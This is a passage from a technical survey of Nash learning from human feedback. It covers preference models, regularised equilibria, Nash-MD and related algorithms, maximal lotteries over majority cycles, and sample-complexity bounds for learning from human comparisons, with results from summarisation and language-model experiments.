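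Xu and colleagues provide some practical support. They compared every pair of 20 language models and ranked them by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the judge's preferences. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes, was 96.4%, compared with 95.0% when they used win rates against one fixed opponent. However, Chatbot Arena also uses a Bradley-Terry fit, so these results cannot show whether scores rank models better than a maximal lottery would.

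Scores also capture some of the strength of people's preferences. In the colour example, suppose the three people who put blue first value it at 1 and red at 0.9, while the other two value red at 1 and blue at 0. Red then has an average value of 0.94 and blue only 0.6, so red, which the scores pick, is a better choice than blue, which the majority picks. But if the three people value red at only 0.1, its average falls to 0.46 and blue is better, although everyone's ranking is the same. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring compromise responses that few people strongly oppose, and cite the usual criticism that this rewards blandness. Maximal lotteries also use the size of each majority, so scores are not alone in reflecting strength of preference. Maximal lotteries use that information better in the worst case, by the measure of Gölz and colleagues.

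A single scale also gives a developer one definite answer to train towards. This is useful when all users should get the same reply, as on a factual question, whereas a lottery over a cycle gives different people different replies. Liu and colleagues regard this property as a fault on questions of opinion, arguing that a model that always returns the top-scored response suppresses minority views. In practice, a reward-trained model keeps some variety because training penalises moving away from the starting model, but that variety reflects the starting model's tendencies as well as people's preferences. The scores are all equal in an exact three-way tie, such as the three-judge cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that chance differences in training would then favour one response, even though two thirds of the judges prefer another response to it.

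## Nash learning from human feedback in language models

A preference model that compares two responses directly can represent majority cycles, which a single score per response cannot. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model to apply equilibrium targets to language models. Its method, NLHF, first fits the preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the first. It then trains the language model towards the equilibrium of the game that these predictions define, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training.

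### The preference model

Munos and colleagues started from an existing language model. They prompted it with a text and two summaries, asked which summary was better, and used a standard function to convert one of the network's outputs into a probability. They then adjusted the network to make the human choices in the data as probable as possible. Developers fit Bradley-Terry scores in the same way, but this network's predictions don't have to follow from differences between scores.

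Unlike a fitted score, the prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often each opponent appears in the data, if the data are unlimited and the network is flexible enough. A developer who collects new comparisons after a round of training can therefore add them to the old ones, whereas Munos and colleagues argue that a reward model has to be relearned. With limited data the advantage is smaller, because networks predict better on the kinds of text they have seen often.

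The theory also requires the predicted probability that text A beats text B and the predicted probability that B beats A to add up to one. A network that reads the two texts in order doesn't guarantee this, and the AI judges that Xu and colleagues tested often changed their answer when the order was reversed. A developer can enforce the condition by running the network in both orders and averaging the first prediction with one minus the second.

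### The regularised game

Write π for the language model in training, π′ for its opponent and μ for the reference model. P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π′, averaged over prompts. The payoff in the regularised game is

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

KL(π, μ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero if the two models are identical, and about 2.3 if π gives each of its possible responses ten times the probability that μ does. The game penalizes each player by τ times its own divergence from the reference. The game stays symmetric, and Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one equilibrium.

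For a single prompt, the equilibrium π* satisfies

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ),

where the sign ∝ leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its win rate against the equilibrium itself. In the cycle with win rates of 60%, 70% and 70%, a reference that treats the three responses equally and a τ of 0.1 give an equilibrium of about 0.31, 0.43 and 0.27, whereas the maximal lottery is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The penalty costs 0.023 in exploitability.

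At equilibrium, no opponent has a regularised payoff above one half, so any rival model whose divergence from the reference is D wins at most 1/2 + τD of its contests against π*. With τ = 0.008, the value in the experiments below, a rival with a divergence of 10 wins at most 58%. The bound is useless against a rival that always gives one particular long answer. If that answer has probability 10⁻³⁰ under the reference, the divergence is 69 and the bound exceeds 100%.

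### The Nash-MD update

Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with Nash-MD, a variant of mirror descent, a standard method that changes probabilities by multiplying them. Let πₜ be the model after t updates and sₜ the step size. Each update first blends the current model with the reference,

mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 − sₜτ) × μ(y)^(sₜτ),

and then raises the probability of responses that do well against the blend,

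πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) × exp(sₜ P(y ≻ mₜ)).

Ordinary self-play, where the opponent is the current model, can keep cycling. If the opponent is the blend instead, the current model itself converges, so the developer doesn't need an average. With step sizes sₜ = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the divergence KL(π*, π_T) after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). For τ = 0.008, this bound falls below 1 only after about 125,000 updates.

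In the first update, s₀τ = 1, so the blend is the reference. The result is what reward-based training with the same penalty would produce if each response's reward were its win rate against the reference. In the example with τ = 0.1, this gives 0.23, 0.45 and 0.32. Later updates reflect changes in the opponent.

No one can list the probabilities of all texts, so the version for neural networks uses samples. For a random prompt, the current model writes one response and the blend writes another. If the preference model gives the first response more than an even chance of being preferred, a gradient step makes it more probable, after allowing for the penalty. Sampling from the exact blend would require a sum over every possible text, so Munos and colleagues instead blend the two models' probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.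 They also choose the reference's weight in the blend freely, from 0, which is self-play, to 1, which is training against the fixed starting model. The convergence theorem does not cover any of these changes.

### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues used 92,820 human comparisons of summaries from TL;DR, a standard summarisation dataset. They trained a preference model and a reward model with 3 billion parameters each. On test comparisons where the human raters were confident, the preference model agreed with them about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%. Starting from one smaller summarisation model, they trained a baseline using the reward model and twelve NLHF models using the preference model, for 10,000 updates each. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, then compared about 2,000 pairs of summaries for every pair of models, in place of human judges. The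 baseline beat the starting model 99.0% of the time. The table gives the win rates of the eight NLHF models that used a blend of the current and starting models as the opponent.

| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
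| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The 59.8% win rate is the best of twelve attempts, which biases it upward. The win rate also drops to 51.9% and recovers to 56.1% as the weight rises. These swings are larger than the sampling error of 2.3 points, so chance differences between training runs probably contribute. No person judged the summaries. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show that the method works in practice, not that it is superior, since the two approaches rely on different learned models.

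The results also don't suggest that cycles explain the gain. The model with weight 0.125 beat all thirteen others, so the maximal lottery over the fourteen models puts all its probability on that model. Three of the other models did form a cycle, in which the reward-trained model beat self-play (51.1%), self-play beat the model with weight 0.5 (50.1%), and that model beat the reward-trained one (50.1%), but all three win rates are within sampling error of a tie.

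The model that trained against a fixed opponent did worst. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have exploited flaws in the preference model. If so, it should have scored well on the preference model, but it also did worse by that measure, beating the starting model 93% of the time, compared with 99% for the best NLHF model. Perhaps it learned slowly, because a model that wins nearly every comparison gets little information from each one.

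### More possible texts than anyone can compare

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token texts is K = 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰. The self-play bounds of order K/ε² would then require more than 10⁵⁰⁰ comparisons for a single prompt, which makes any bound proportional to K impractical here. Bounds that grow with the logarithm of K are still useful, because the natural logarithm of 10⁵⁰⁰ is only about 1,150.

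The summarisation data cover almost none of the possible pairs, so NLHF depends on how well the preference model predicts people's choices between texts that no one has compared. The number of comparisons needed to train the model to do this depends on how simple the pattern in people's preferences is, not on how many texts exist.

With so many alternatives, no single text is likely to beat all the others, either. Maura-Rivero and colleagues respond to this objection with the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, the set might contain many good summaries, none of which beats all the rest. A maximal lottery never picks a response from outside the set. This guarantee is useful if the set is small, but the set could include nearly every response if long chains of narrow majorities link good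 texts to bad ones.

### How the preference model's errors reach the language model

Suppose the preference model's predictions are each off by at most η, and training ends with a language model whose exploitability is ε₀ when computed from those predictions. The language model's true exploitability is then at most η + ε₀, by the same argument as for an estimated matrix.

This guarantee depends on the largest error. A small average error on the training data is much less reassuring, because training raises the probability of whatever the preference model overrates, however rare it was in the data. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's responses has some flaw, such as a confident false claim. The preference model predicts that flawed responses beat ordinary ones 90% of the time, when in fact they lose 90% of the time. If the reference model writes both responses in each comparison,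 only about two comparisons in a million include a flawed one, so the average error is below two millionths. In the regularised game, the ratio of flawed to ordinary responses at equilibrium is about

10⁻⁶ × e^(0.4/τ).

With τ = 0.008, almost all of the trained model's responses are flawed, and its exploitability is 0.4. With τ = 0.05, only about 0.3% of its responses are flawed. A strong penalty therefore limits the damage from such errors, but it also limits what the model can learn from correct predictions.

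Test accuracy would not reveal this problem, since the test set would hardly ever contain a flawed response. Accuracy also doesn't measure η, because on a pair where people split 60 to 40, even a perfect preference model agrees with a random person only 60% of the time.

In the summarisation experiment, models trained on the preference model had much higher win rates when the preference model was the judge than when PaLM 2 was. Self-play beat the reward-trained model 74% of the time with the preference model as judge, but 49% of the time with PaLM 2. For the best NLHF model, the figures were 77% and 60%. PaLM 2 makes mistakes too, but the 25-point gap for self-play suggests that training had raised the preference model's ratings in ways that did not improve the summaries.

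### Human comparisons and model queries

Papers on NLHF often use the same words, such as "samples" or "preference queries", for both the number of human comparisons used to train the preference model and the number of times the training algorithm then queries that model. Only the comparisons take annotators' time, since the queries need only computing. Munos and colleagues trained their preference model on 92,820 comparisons, and the 10,000 updates that followed needed no further human answers.

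The two budgets are the same if people answer during training. Munos and colleagues describe this variant, in which a person's choice, recorded as 1 or 0, replaces the predicted probability. This avoids the preference model's errors, but annotators have to respond as soon as the language model has written the two texts.

The convergence bound for Nash-MD concerns the second budget. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the bound assumes a known preference model, whereas later work by Ye and colleagues also covers learning one from data. More computation can reduce ε₀, but reducing η requires better predictions, which usually require more human comparisons.

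### Faster convergence with a known preference model

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, reduce the second budget sharply. In each step, their algorithm works out how an opponent would improve on the current model, and then updates the current model against that improved opponent. After k steps, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most

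(1 + 2τ)^(−k) / (2τ).

With τ = 0.008, reducing the divergence to 0.01 takes about 550 steps of two queries each. The Nash-MD bound is about 12.5 million updates.

For the original game without a penalty, Tiapkin and colleagues' method needs on the order of 1/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, which they call the sample complexity. Each query returns the exact win rate of every response against a given model, so this result is consistent with the earlier lower bound of order K/ε² on human comparisons. For 10⁵⁰⁰ texts and an exploitability of 0.05, the formula gives about 2.2 million steps, each requiring two lists of 10⁵⁰⁰ win rates. In practice, a developer has to estimate these win rates from samples, and Tiapkin and colleagues also analyse an approximate version that does so.

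In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty, which always shifts the equilibrium somewhat. Their method, optimistic multiplicative weights, uses the latest win rates as a forecast of the next ones. After an initial phase, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor in every step, so each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of steps. Each step is a single gradient update, whereas Nash-MD and most of its successors solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

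However, the initial phase can be very long. The bound on its length includes the factor K²/p⁶, where p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Since p is at most 1/K, the bound grows at least as fast as K⁸, apart from a factor that depends on the starting point. The theorem also requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability, which rules out a Condorcet winner and conflicts with the small supports that maximal lotteries usually have. Chen and colleagues cite a proof from another paper that, for a broad class of methods including theirs, the current strategies can converge arbitrarily slowly, even with two options per player.

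Chen and colleagues describe Nash-MD's convergence as equally fast, although its published bound falls only as 1/T. The analysis by Munos and colleagues gives some basis for both descriptions. With a constant step size s, their inequality shows that the divergence shrinks by a constant factor per update, but only down to a floor of 2s/τ. Driving the divergence toward zero requires a shrinking step size, which produces the slower 1/T rate.

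### Training a model to randomise over a cycle

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF's objective, without the penalty, is the maximal lottery over all texts up to a given length. The proof counts indifference as half a vote for each side. Annotators usually have to choose one text, but the result still holds if indifferent annotators choose at random. It fails if they tend to pick the text shown first, so the developer should randomise the order.

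They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, which had to name a favourite colour. Each dataset had 2,048 simulated comparisons. They used reward-based training on one copy and, on another, self-play preference optimisation, a method related to NLHF that scores several sampled answers against one another. In the earlier example of five voters, the reward-trained copy nearly always answered red, which has the highest average win rate, and the self-play copy nearly always answered blue, the majority's first choice. When green was not an option, both answered blue. When three equal groups of voters formed a cycle, the self-play copy named each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-trained copy always answered green.

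These results show that gradient training can move a language model's probabilities to a maximal lottery. They don't test a preference model, because the self-play copy looked up win rates in a table of the simulated votes, with nearly 700 comparisons for each pair of colours. The cycle is also a weak test of the optimisation, because the self-play training included a bonus for varied answers, which alone pushes the three probabilities towards equality. A cycle whose maximal lottery is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would have separated the effect of the optimisation from that of the bonus.

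Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is more stable than the result of reward-based training when the population changes slightly. In their example, three groups of people, each about a third of the population, create a cycle among three responses. Reward-based training always picks response 1 if the first group is slightly smaller than the others, and always picks response 2 if it is slightly larger. The equilibrium hardly changes, and with the first group at 32.3% and the others at 33.8% each, it gives the responses probabilities of 0.338, 0.338 and 0.323. But the majorities in this example are about two to one, and the equilibrium is far less stable when majorities are narrow.

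### How much the equilibrium adds to reward-based training

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, work out when NLHF gives a different result from reward-based training. They describe preferences by a utility U(x,y), which is larger the more people prefer y to x. If U is additive, meaning that it is the sum of a term in x and a term in y, the regularised equilibrium is exactly the model that reward-based training would produce with the y term as the reward.

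When U is only approximately additive, the first round of a simple NLHF algorithm is nearly the same as reward-based training in which the reward is each response's average utility against the reference. The second round adds the main correction for the part of U that no score can represent, and later rounds change little. If the correction is small, a developer could therefore get most of the benefit of NLHF from two rounds. The correction can arise even when majorities don't cycle, as in the earlier A-B-C example, where no additive utility fits the win rates.

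Koriyama and Liang also doubt that an equilibrium, which protects against the worst possible opponent, is always the right target for a generative model. They propose a random process that repeatedly replaces a response with another, favouring texts that people prefer to the current one, and take its long-run distribution as the target. When U is nearly additive, this distribution is almost the same as the NLHF equilibrium, so the choice matters mainly when no single scale comes close to describing people's preferences. In that case, the welfare guarantee of Gölz and colleagues is an argument for the equilibrium.

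## Preference models with limited structure: feature dimension replaces the number of responses

The lower bound of order K/ε² assumed K unrelated responses, any of which could be the hidden winner, and comparisons among the others did not help identify it. But texts are related, and people who prefer one concise answer to a rambling one will probably prefer similar concise answers too. A preference model can capture such regularities by describing each response with d numbers, called features, and predicting every comparison from them. The learner then only has to estimate a fixed number of parameters, even if there are unlimited possible responses.

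### Counting parameters

Each response y has a list of d features, φ(y). The simplest model scores each response by a weighted sum of its features and derives win rates from differences in scores. With d = 1,000, it has 1,000 parameters. This is a Bradley-Terry model, so it cannot represent a cycle.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a model that can. It sets

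P(y ≻ y′) = F(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)),

where F is the Bradley-Terry function from before and Θ is a d-by-d matrix of unknown numbers. Each entry of Θ describes how one feature fares against another, such as detail in one answer against brevity in the other. Swapping the two responses must turn a win rate of 60% into 40%, so Θ has to be skew-symmetric. That leaves d(d − 1)/2 free entries, or 499,500 for d = 1,000. If every response has a feature of its own, d equals K and the model is an unrestricted preference matrix.

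Limiting the rank of Θ reduces the number of free parameters. The rank of a skew-symmetric matrix is always even, and a matrix of rank 2 has the form Θ = uvᵀ − vuᵀ, where u and v are lists of d numbers. Three of these 2d numbers are redundant, so the model has 2d − 3 free parameters, or 1,997 when d = 1,000. A matrix of rank 2r has r(2d − 2r − 1) free parameters, which is 9,945 for rank 10 and the same d.

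### A cycle from a matrix of rank 2

The rank-2 model describes each response y by two numbers, a = u·φ(y) and b = v·φ(y), which are its coordinates in the plane. The log-odds that y beats y′ are ab′ − a′b, which equals the product of the two points' distances from the origin and the sine of the angle from the first point to the second. A response therefore beats every response that lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart on the unit circle form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time.

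*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) points out that Bradley-Terry scores also have rank 2. In the plane, they correspond to points on a line that does not pass through the origin. More generally, if all the points lie on one side of some line through the origin, the most clockwise response is a Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. If the points surround the origin, there is no Condorcet winner.

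Rank 2 is enough for any three responses whose win rates are all strictly between 0 and 100%, but not for every set of four. The earlier example from Liu and colleagues has three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. At rank 2, the three in the cycle must surround the origin, so no fourth response can beat them all, and the example needs rank 4.

Low rank also limits how many responses a maximal lottery has to include. If the margins themselves have rank 2r, a mixture's margin against any opponent depends on only 2r averages over the mixture. A mixture of at most 2r + 1 responses can reproduce any such set of averages, so some maximal lottery uses at most 2r + 1 responses, however many exist.

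### The eluder dimension

Parameter counts are a good guide to sample complexity when later comparisons resemble those in the data. But training moves a language model towards new responses, and its best opponent may use responses that nobody has compared. Theorists therefore use the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of comparisons can be if none can be predicted from the ones before it. A comparison can't be predicted if two candidate preference functions disagree about it despite agreeing closely on all the earlier ones.

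Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, define the surprise of a new pair as the largest value, over all candidates P₁ and P₂, of

|P₁ − P₂| on the new pair / √(λ + sum of (P₁ − P₂)² over earlier pairs),

where λ is a small positive constant. The eluder dimension, written E here, is the largest total that the squared surprises can reach over a given number of rounds, if each counts for at most 1.

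With a linear reward, a comparison can be very surprising only if the difference between the two feature lists is not a combination of earlier differences. This can happen about d times, and repeated small surprises add a logarithmic factor. For the bilinear model, the same reasoning gives about d²/2.

Low rank does not reduce this number. Suppose there are d responses, each with a single non-zero feature. One candidate function predicts that every pair ties, and another differs only in predicting that response 3 beats response 7. The second function's matrix has rank 2. The class contains such a function for each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so even if every other pair ties, the learner cannot tell whether the remaining pair does.

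| Model, with d = 1,000 | Free parameters | Eluder dimension, ignoring logarithms | Can represent cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | 1,000 | about 1,000 | no |
| Bilinear, rank 2 | 1,997 | about 499,500 | yes |
| Bilinear, rank 10 | 9,945 | about 499,500 | yes |
| Bilinear, unrestricted | 499,500 | about 499,500 | yes |

### Learning with a general class of preference functions

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, derive the number of comparisons from the eluder dimension. They assume that the true preference function belongs to a known class of N functions, and that the developer can compute the regularised equilibrium for any function in the class. Saha and Krishnamurthy also assumed a known class, but their bound still included the number of responses K, which does not appear in the result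 of Ye, Xiong and colleagues.

Training proceeds in T rounds. In each round, the developer fits a preference function to all the answers so far and computes its equilibrium, which becomes the main model. The developer then chooses a second model, the enhancer, to make the win rate between the two as uncertain as possible given past data. Judges compare m pairs of responses, one from each model. To reach an error of ε, it is enough to take

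T ≥ 2E and m = 18 T ln(2TN/δ)/ε².

The error here is the regularised gap, which is how far the best opponent's payoff exceeds one half when both sides incur the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The total number of comparisons is of order E² ln N/ε².

The squared surprises add up to at most E, which is at most T/2, so in some round the squared surprise is at most one half. In that round, the fitted function's error against the most uncertain opponent is at most its error on past data plus a small constant, and a large enough m makes both small. The theorem does not identify the round, so the developer has to pick the best main model with a validation set.

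With an eluder dimension of 10, a million candidate functions, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 20 rounds of about 3 million comparisons each, or 59 million in total. The total is the same whether there are a hundred responses or 10⁵⁰⁰. But for a bilinear model with a thousand features, the formula gives about a million rounds, with a new model in each.

Ye and colleagues ran their online method for three rounds, with another language model as the judge. For the enhancer, they took the best of four responses from the main model. The resulting model won 78% of its comparisons with a model trained on a fixed dataset, but the same judge had supplied the training feedback. With GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval 2, a different set of prompts, the online model won 17.7% of its comparisons with a fixed opponent, and the model trained on the fixed dataset won 9.4%. The experiment does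 not isolate the effect of exploration, because the online method also used the judge more often per prompt to find the best of four responses.

### Greedy sampling and logarithmic regret

Wu and colleagues show that the enhancer is unnecessary if the penalty is strong. Their method, greedy sampling, draws the first response from the equilibrium of the current fitted preference function and the second from the reference model. The developer refits the function after each comparison. As before, the function class must contain the true function.

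Regret is now the sum of the regularised gaps over n comparisons. Writing τ for the strength of the penalty, as in the last section, Wu and colleagues bound it by order

e^(1/τ) × E × ln(nN/δ).

Ye and colleagues' approach gives regret of order √n, so reaching an average gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. Logarithmic regret reduces this to order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

Greedy sampling works because the penalty limits how far the equilibrium can move from the reference model. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the equilibrium formula in the last section implies that every response has between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times its reference probability. Sampling from the reference model will therefore eventually produce every response that matters for the equilibrium.

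"Eventually" can mean a long time, because the factor e^(1/τ) is 2.7 for τ = 1 but about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and about 10⁵⁴ for τ = 0.008, the value in the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues. Lee and colleagues apply the result to the bilinear model and get the even larger factor e^(9/τ).

Wu and colleagues ran simulations with six responses and τ = 1. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods that explore deliberately. But at τ = 1 the penalty is so strong that every response keeps at least 37% of its reference probability, so greedy sampling keeps exploring anyway. The simulations therefore do not test greedy sampling where exploration would be difficult.

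### Why the error is squared

The rate is also faster because the penalty makes the regularised gap proportional to the square of the estimation error. The argument is short for a single prompt and a finite preference matrix.

Suppose each predicted win rate is within η of the truth. Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the predicted game, and let π̃ be its strongest opponent under the true preferences. According to the predictions, π̂ at least ties with π̃. The gap is therefore no larger than the error in the predicted win rate of π̂ against π̃. If π̃ were the same as π̂, this error would be zero, because any model ties with itself under both the predicted and the true preferences. The error can grow only as the two move apart, so

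gap ≤ η × D,

where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that π̂ and π̃ give to each response.

The penalty limits D. A property of the Kullback-Leibler divergence called strong convexity means that the best reply can be far from π̂ only if it does much better than π̂ itself would as an opponent:

gap ≥ τD²/2.

Combining the two inequalities gives D ≤ 2η/τ, so gap ≤ 2η²/τ. The argument from earlier sections, which ignores the penalty, gives gap ≤ η. Both bounds hold, and the table shows the smaller one.

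| Largest error in a predicted win rate | Gap, ignoring the penalty | Gap with τ = 0.1 | Gap with τ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 percentage point | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.00025 |

The squared bound helps only when η is below τ/2. For τ = 0.008, the error must be under 0.4 percentage points. The standard error for a single pair falls to that level after about 16,000 comparisons, so a developer with a weak penalty and ordinary amounts of data would not benefit.

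Lee and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the bilinear model. Earlier proofs, including that of Wu and colleagues, relied on the exact formula for the equilibrium under the Kullback-Leibler penalty. Lee and colleagues need only strong convexity, so their result also covers other penalties, such as the chi-squared divergence.

### How the bilinear model's cost depends on dimension and rank

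To work out how many comparisons it takes to estimate Θ, Lee and colleagues assume that the developer has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of feature space. Their coverage constant C is the average squared size of the features in the least represented direction. Each feature list has Euclidean length at most 1, so C is at most 1/d, and it is lower if some kinds of response are rare.

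They analyse two methods. The first is a form of greedy sampling in which the second response comes from the exploration policy. Its regret after n comparisons is at most of order

d⁴(ln n)²/(τC) or d² ln n √(n/C),

whichever is smaller. This replaces the factor e^(1/τ) with 1/τ, in exchange for the coverage assumption. With the best possible C, an average gap of ε takes on the order of d⁵/(τε) or d⁵/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms. The bound does not improve if Θ has low rank.

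The second method, explore-then-commit, does use low rank. The developer collects random comparisons from the exploration policy, fits Θ with a penalty that favours low rank, and then plays the resulting equilibrium for all remaining rounds. The regret is at most of order

√(rn/τ)/C² or (rn²/C⁴)^(1/3),

depending on how long the developer explores. As a function of n, this is worse than logarithmic regret. But regret also counts the rounds after exploration ends, while a developer who wants one finished model pays only for the exploration. From the same analysis, a gap of ε takes on the order of rd⁴/(τε) or rd⁴/ε² exploratory comparisons when C is close to 1/d. That is lower than the bound for greedy sampling by a factor of d/r, and the developer can send out all the comparisons in one batch.

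For d = 1,000, rank 2 and ε = 0.05, d⁴/ε² is still 400 trillion. Learning a full preference matrix takes on the order of K²/ε² comparisons, so by growth rates alone the bilinear bound is better only with more than d² = 1,000,000 responses. Nearly unanimous preferences raise the bound further, because an almost certain answer gives little information about the log-odds. If the model allows win rates of 99%, the bound for explore-then-commit is about 640 times higher than if all contests were close. The model has only 1,997 parameters, which suggests that much better results may be possible, at least for responses that resemble those in the data.

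### When a model does not sample the responses it needs

Lee and colleagues assume an exploration policy, but many practical methods simply compare responses from the current language model. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that this can fail badly. They study INPO, which updates a language model directly from comparisons of its own responses, without a separate preference model. On a problem they construct, the gap stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1 − δ until the total number of comparisons exceeds about

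δe^(1/(4τ))/4.

For τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is less than one comparison, so the result is trivial. For τ = 0.008, it is about 470 billion. Learning is difficult when the penalty is weak because the equilibrium can rely on a response that the reference model almost never produces. The current model doesn't produce it either, so no comparisons show how good it is.

Their remedy, ENPO, adds an explorer, which serves a similar purpose to the enhancer of Ye and colleagues. The explorer produces responses on which the current model and some alternative model still differ greatly, relative to their differences on past data. ENPO also keeps each new model close to the last one. With both changes, the regret over T rounds is of order √T, and the constants grow only polynomially as the penalty weakens.

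ENPO uses more comparisons in each round than in the last, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of how much data it needs. In round t, it re-estimates the win rate of every response it has collected, about t² of them, with t comparisons each. A hundred rounds take about 26 million comparisons. The average gap after T rounds falls like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds and about 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to reduce the batch sizes.

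The variant BENPO fits a preference function and, for each prompt, searches for the most informative response. The sum of its gaps is at most of order E ln(TN/δ)/τ, so it has logarithmic regret with a factor of only 1/τ. For the bilinear model, E is about d² and ln N is roughly the number of free parameters. At one comparison per round, this suggests on the order of d⁴/(τε) comparisons for an unrestricted Θ and rd³/(τε) for low rank, without a coverage constant. But searching over all possible responses is not feasible for text. Nan and colleagues state that the bound of Lee and colleagues grows exponentially in 1/τ, but the theorem of Lee and colleagues has no such factor because it assumes coverage instead.

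Nan and colleagues tested a simplified version, DENPO, on the open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo and averaged over three training runs. Before this training, the model scored 28.6%.

| Penalty τ | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025, smallest step size | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| 0.0025, double the step size | 44.2% | 45.5% |
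| 0.00125, four times the step size | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| 0.000625, eight times the step size | 26.8% | 47.9% |

INPO gets worse as the penalty weakens, while DENPO does not. This fits the theory, but the step size grew at the same time, and DENPO also includes the change that keeps successive models close together, so the gain may come from stability instead of exploration. At each method's best setting, the difference is only two points, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 points between runs. The training feedback came from a reward model, so the preferences contained no cycles. INPO also did well at τ = 0.0025, where the lower bound exceeds 10⁴⁰ comparisons. A high win rate does not establish low exploitability, but this result suggests that ordinary training problems are much easier than the constructed one.

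### The price of the faster rate

The faster rate applies to the regularised equilibrium, not to the maximal lottery. The last section's bound on a rival's win rate shows how much this matters. If the gap is g and the reference model gives response j probability μ(j), then j can win at most

1/2 + g + τ ln(1/μ(j))

of its contests against the trained model. With a hundred responses and a reference that treats them equally, the last term is 4.6τ. To guarantee an exploitability of 0.05, a developer could allow 0.025 for the gap and 0.025 for the penalty, which requires τ = 0.0054.

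To approach the maximal lottery, τ has to shrink in proportion to ε, so a bound of order 1/(τε) becomes one of order 1/ε² and loses its better dependence on ε. It therefore does not conflict with the earlier lower bound of K/ε². Bounds that contain e^(1/τ) become far worse, since this factor is about 10⁸⁰ at τ = 0.0054.

The faster rate is useful to a developer who wants the regularised equilibrium for its own sake. One reason Ye and colleagues give for wanting it is the protection against the preference model's errors described in the last section. Another is that human judges make mistakes or may not be representative, so a developer may not want to follow their majorities fully. On this view, τ expresses how much the developer trusts the comparisons.

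### Sparse rewards and low-rank matrices without features

Sparsity reduces the number of comparisons further. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies linear rewards that depend on only k of the d features. The best achievable estimation error after n comparisons is of order d/n in general, but (k/n) ln(d/k) for sparse rewards. If only ten of 1,000 features matter, the same accuracy takes about 22 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants, even when the learner doesn't know which ten. But a sparse reward is still a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle.

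Lee and Chen allow cycles and need no features. They assume that the K-by-K matrix of log-odds is approximately low-rank, and estimate it from random pairs. If a fraction p of all pairs appears in the data, the average squared error in the win rates is of order 1/√(pK), with a constant that grows with the rank. They prove that no method can improve on this rate. For a given average accuracy, the number of comparisons therefore grows in proportion to K instead of K². But halving the typical error takes 16 times as many comparisons, instead of the usual four.

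As with the preference model in NLHF, a small average error doesn't guarantee low exploitability. A typical error of five percentage points can include errors of 50 points on 1% of the pairs. With a hundred responses, those pairs could be half of the contests involving one strong response. Lee and Chen describe a further step that makes every entry accurate, but it requires the matrix to be exactly low-rank.

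They applied their method to professional matches of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which one tactic can counter another. In their best model, more than 70% of sets of three players violated the assumption of a common ranking. Such a violation can be milder than a cycle. For example, one player may do better against a second player than against a third, although the second usually beats the third. The method also performed well on tennis matches, where a common ranking largely holds, so allowing for cycles need not reduce accuracy much when they are rare.

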